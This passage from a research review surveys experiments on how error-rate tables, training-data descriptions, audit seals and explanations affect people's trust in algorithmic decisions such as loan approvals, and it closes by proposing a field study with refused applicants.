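Workers who passed rated a heavily biased algorithm as fairer than workers who failed rated an unbiased one. A good worker who fails has some evidence that the algorithm makes mistakes. But workers who had expected to fail also gave lower ratings when they failed, so self-interest probably explains part of the difference.

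The size of the bias effect may depend on the table of error rates. Wang and colleagues tried only one pattern of biased rates, and the table did not show whether the errors helped or harmed the people concerned. A 10.7% error rate for women could mean that the algorithm failed good workers or passed bad ones. A table of wrongful failures might have lowered the ratings further.

The descriptions of how the organisation built and used the algorithm had no significant effect on ratings on average, and together they explained less than 1% of the variation. But biased error rates lowered ratings by about half a point more when workers had read that the organisation published details about the algorithm. The workers never saw those details, so they cannot have learned anything from them, even though their harsher ratings of the biased system look like warranted trust. Wang and colleagues suggest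 that openness may have led people to expect more fairness. The effect was also one of ten such combinations in the analysis, and its plausible range runs from almost nothing to nearly a full point.

A clearer result was that bias lowered the algorithm's rating by about a point more when an outside company had built it than when the organisation's own staff had. Workers may have assumed that insiders had a good reason for the unequal rates. If so, knowing who built the algorithm led them to excuse a bias that was just as harmful.

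### Descriptions of training data

Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, turned the datasheet format into short questions and answers for ordinary users, covering topics such as how the training data were collected, whom they described and what problems they had. The 27 participants each read these descriptions for four imaginary systems. The data for bail decisions and facial expression recognition had obvious faults, such as small samples and few people from some groups, while the data for university admissions and speaker recognition were fairly balanced.

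Participants trusted the systems with balanced data more, giving them a median trust score of 31, compared with 26.5 for the others, on a scale from 6 to 42. They also rated these systems as fairer. In interviews, 22 of the 27 said the contents of the descriptions had affected their trust. The other five said that having a description at all was enough to raise it. One of them trusted the systems more because somebody had released the information.

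This experiment varied process information and included bad data, so it comes close to a test of warranted trust. However, the faulty data always belonged to the same two systems, and people may distrust software that recommends bail more than software that recognises voices. Giving half the participants balanced bail data and faulty speaker data would have separated the effect of the data from the effect of the task. Participants also always read a description before judging a system, so the good descriptions may have raised trust, the bad ones may have lowered it, or both.

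Eighteen participants said the demographic figures influenced them most. Such figures can reassure people wrongly, since balanced data do not guarantee equal error rates.

Some participants with machine-learning experience feared that laypeople would not follow the descriptions, but the laypeople reported little difficulty. Their reports are weak evidence that they understood, since people can misread a table without noticing. *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), a later study of 32 people, compared short and detailed descriptions of training data. The detailed descriptions raised trust, perceived fairness and people's sense of understanding. Participants preferred them even though they took more mental effort.

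Both versions gave the same core facts, so the extra trust did not come from better data. Detail can justify more confidence if it answers a reader's doubts, but it can also just look thorough. The researchers tried to measure understanding by asking participants to criticise each system. *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) considers this an imperfect measure, because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same facts. It also warns that detailed descriptions may leave people thinking they understand more than they do. Questions with right answers would help to check this. For example, researchers could ask whether three errors among 60 older borrowers show that a model is more accurate for them than for everyone else. Answering yes would show that a participant had overestimated how much the figures prove.

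### Seals and audit labels

Many people will see process information only as a certification label. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others chosen to match the census. They used an existing label from the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation, and asked about six uses of AI, including loan approval. The label significantly raised trust and willingness to use the systems, especially where the stakes were high.

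The label gives very little process information, since it shows only that a system passed an audit. The researchers did not test whether it would also make people trust a system that should have failed the audit. Its scope is also a problem, because 29 of the 35 criteria behind it concern security, data protection and reliability, and only six concern fair treatment of users. A borrower who saw it on a lender's website could easily think that auditors had examined the lending model for bias. Interviewees seemed partly aware of such limits. They thought labels could relieve worries about privacy more easily than worries about a model's performance, and they strongly preferred independent audits.

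*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust, although they raised it among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted verification, although they understood seals about it least. This suggests that people can find a check reassuring without knowing what it involved. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), some people wanted a central body to issue labels, while others valued being able to inspect the certification framework themselves.

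The most recent experiments, in *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), again found that a simple label raised trust and people's intention to use a system. Labels that listed principles of trustworthy AI increased that intention further. After seeing labelled systems, people also trusted unlabelled ones less. Under a voluntary scheme, this distrust can be misplaced, because a small lender may have a sound model but no money for an audit. The distrust would be sensible if nearly every good system had a label.

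This report draws on two further experiments only through summaries by a vendor, OwnYourAI, so they deserve less weight. OwnYourAI's *Explained or Certified?* describes a study of 436 people in which explanations improved understanding but seals had no effect on trust. OwnYourAI reports that in the other experiment, people gave certified systems an average trust score of 3.53 before using them, compared with 3.19 for uncertified ones, and were slightly less vigilant with the certified systems. If that result holds up, a mistaken certificate could do harm both by recommending a bad system and by making people less likely to notice its faults.

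### Related experiments on explanation

Several studies often cited in debates about transparency varied something other than process information. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people about loan decisions, varying explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest a decision rather than disclosure of training or testing. Explanations made people think the lender had informed them more fairly, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight helped. A lender that wants to seem fair might gain more from a working appeals process than from a longer report, though the experiment did not compare the two.

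*AI Resource Allocation* (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 929 people in Germany. An imaginary AI system allocated work tasks, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places. Participants gave their preferences and then saw no explanation, a short list of the factors the system had considered, or a technical account with a diagram of a neural network. Neither explanation covered how the system was trained or tested.

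Whether people got the outcome they wanted had by far the strongest effect on how fair they thought the system was and how much they trusted it. On average, the explanations made no difference. For every measure, the data were hundreds of times more likely under a model in which explanations had no effect than under one in which they did. Such ratios depend on how large an effect the researchers assume is possible, so which model the data support matters more than the exact ratio.

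This finding agrees with Wang and colleagues about how strongly a favourable result influences people, but it does not show that process information is useless. The explanations gave people no reason to think the system good or bad, so they had little reason to change how much they trusted it. An experiment on warranted trust would have needed a version in which the explanation revealed a fault.

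In February 2019, the ICO helped to commission two citizens' juries for its joint project with the Alan Turing Institute. In a citizens' jury, ordinary people hear from experts and discuss a question at length. The 36 jurors, in Coventry and Manchester, each took part for five days. They had to choose among three imaginary systems: one that was 75% accurate and fully explained, one 85% accurate and partly explained, and one 95% accurate with no explanation.

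In the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report*, most jurors chose the most accurate system when the task was diagnosing strokes or matching kidney donors. They mostly preferred a system with an explanation when the task was shortlisting job applicants or selecting offenders for rehabilitation. Only one juror thought AI decisions should come with explanations where people would not normally explain theirs.

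The juries did not vary process information, and nobody asked the jurors what an explanation should contain. But an accuracy figure is process information, so jurors who chose the 95% system in effect accepted a test result in place of an explanation, at least in medicine. They had no reason to doubt the figure, whereas a real patient would have to ask who had measured it and on whom.

Some jurors wanted explanations in recruitment and criminal justice to prove there was no bias. A test report would have served that purpose better, since a single rejection rarely reveals bias. The ICO suggests that people who cannot follow a system's reasoning may want information about its verification or safety instead.

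The ICO acknowledges that the choice between accuracy and explanation was also somewhat artificial, and that the questions may have led jurors to think about the majority who would get a correct decision. The most accurate system would still be wrong about 50 of every 1,000 patients, and those 50 might value an explanation more than the jurors did.

### What paid participants cannot show

In 2023, *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* proposed explaining how developers had built a system, including what they took for granted, so that people could challenge it. It listed evaluating such explanations as an open challenge. Most researchers have since used vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary situations, with participants who have nothing at stake. Esch and colleagues, for example, note that their participants knew the decisions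 would not affect them.

Real refusals differ from experiments in ways that could push the results in either direction. Someone who badly needs a loan may study a test report more closely than a participant earning $20, or may be too upset to read it. Participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment had to pass a quiz before they could continue, whereas a refused applicant can ignore the letter. Applicants may also have trouble finding the information, as the students who searched for New York's hiring audits often could not find one.

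The people whom lenders refuse may also differ from those who volunteer for studies. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, failing barely changed the ratings of participants with more than a bachelor's degree but greatly changed those of less educated participants. This difference is uncertain because the highly educated group had only 70 people. If it holds, a highly educated sample would underestimate how much a refusal affects people's judgement.

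Ratings also don't measure what people do next. An applicant who is refused a loan may correct an error in her file, ask for a review, seek advice or try another lender. She might do none of these even if she considers the model unfair. She might also discover that the lender recorded her debts wrongly, despite having considered the model fair.

A lender could study this by randomly sending refused applicants either its usual letter or the same letter with test results for each group, then counting how many ask for a review. If 2% normally do so, it would need about 3,800 letters of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 3%. To tell whether the results helped people judge the model better, researchers would also have to check how many reviews found a mistake, and whether requests rose more where the results were bad.

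That comparison would need several lenders, since nobody should use a biased model on real borrowers for an experiment. The models lenders already use probably differ enough. The researchers could also send the same results to debt advisers and journalists, who are more likely than a refused applicant to have read such a report before.
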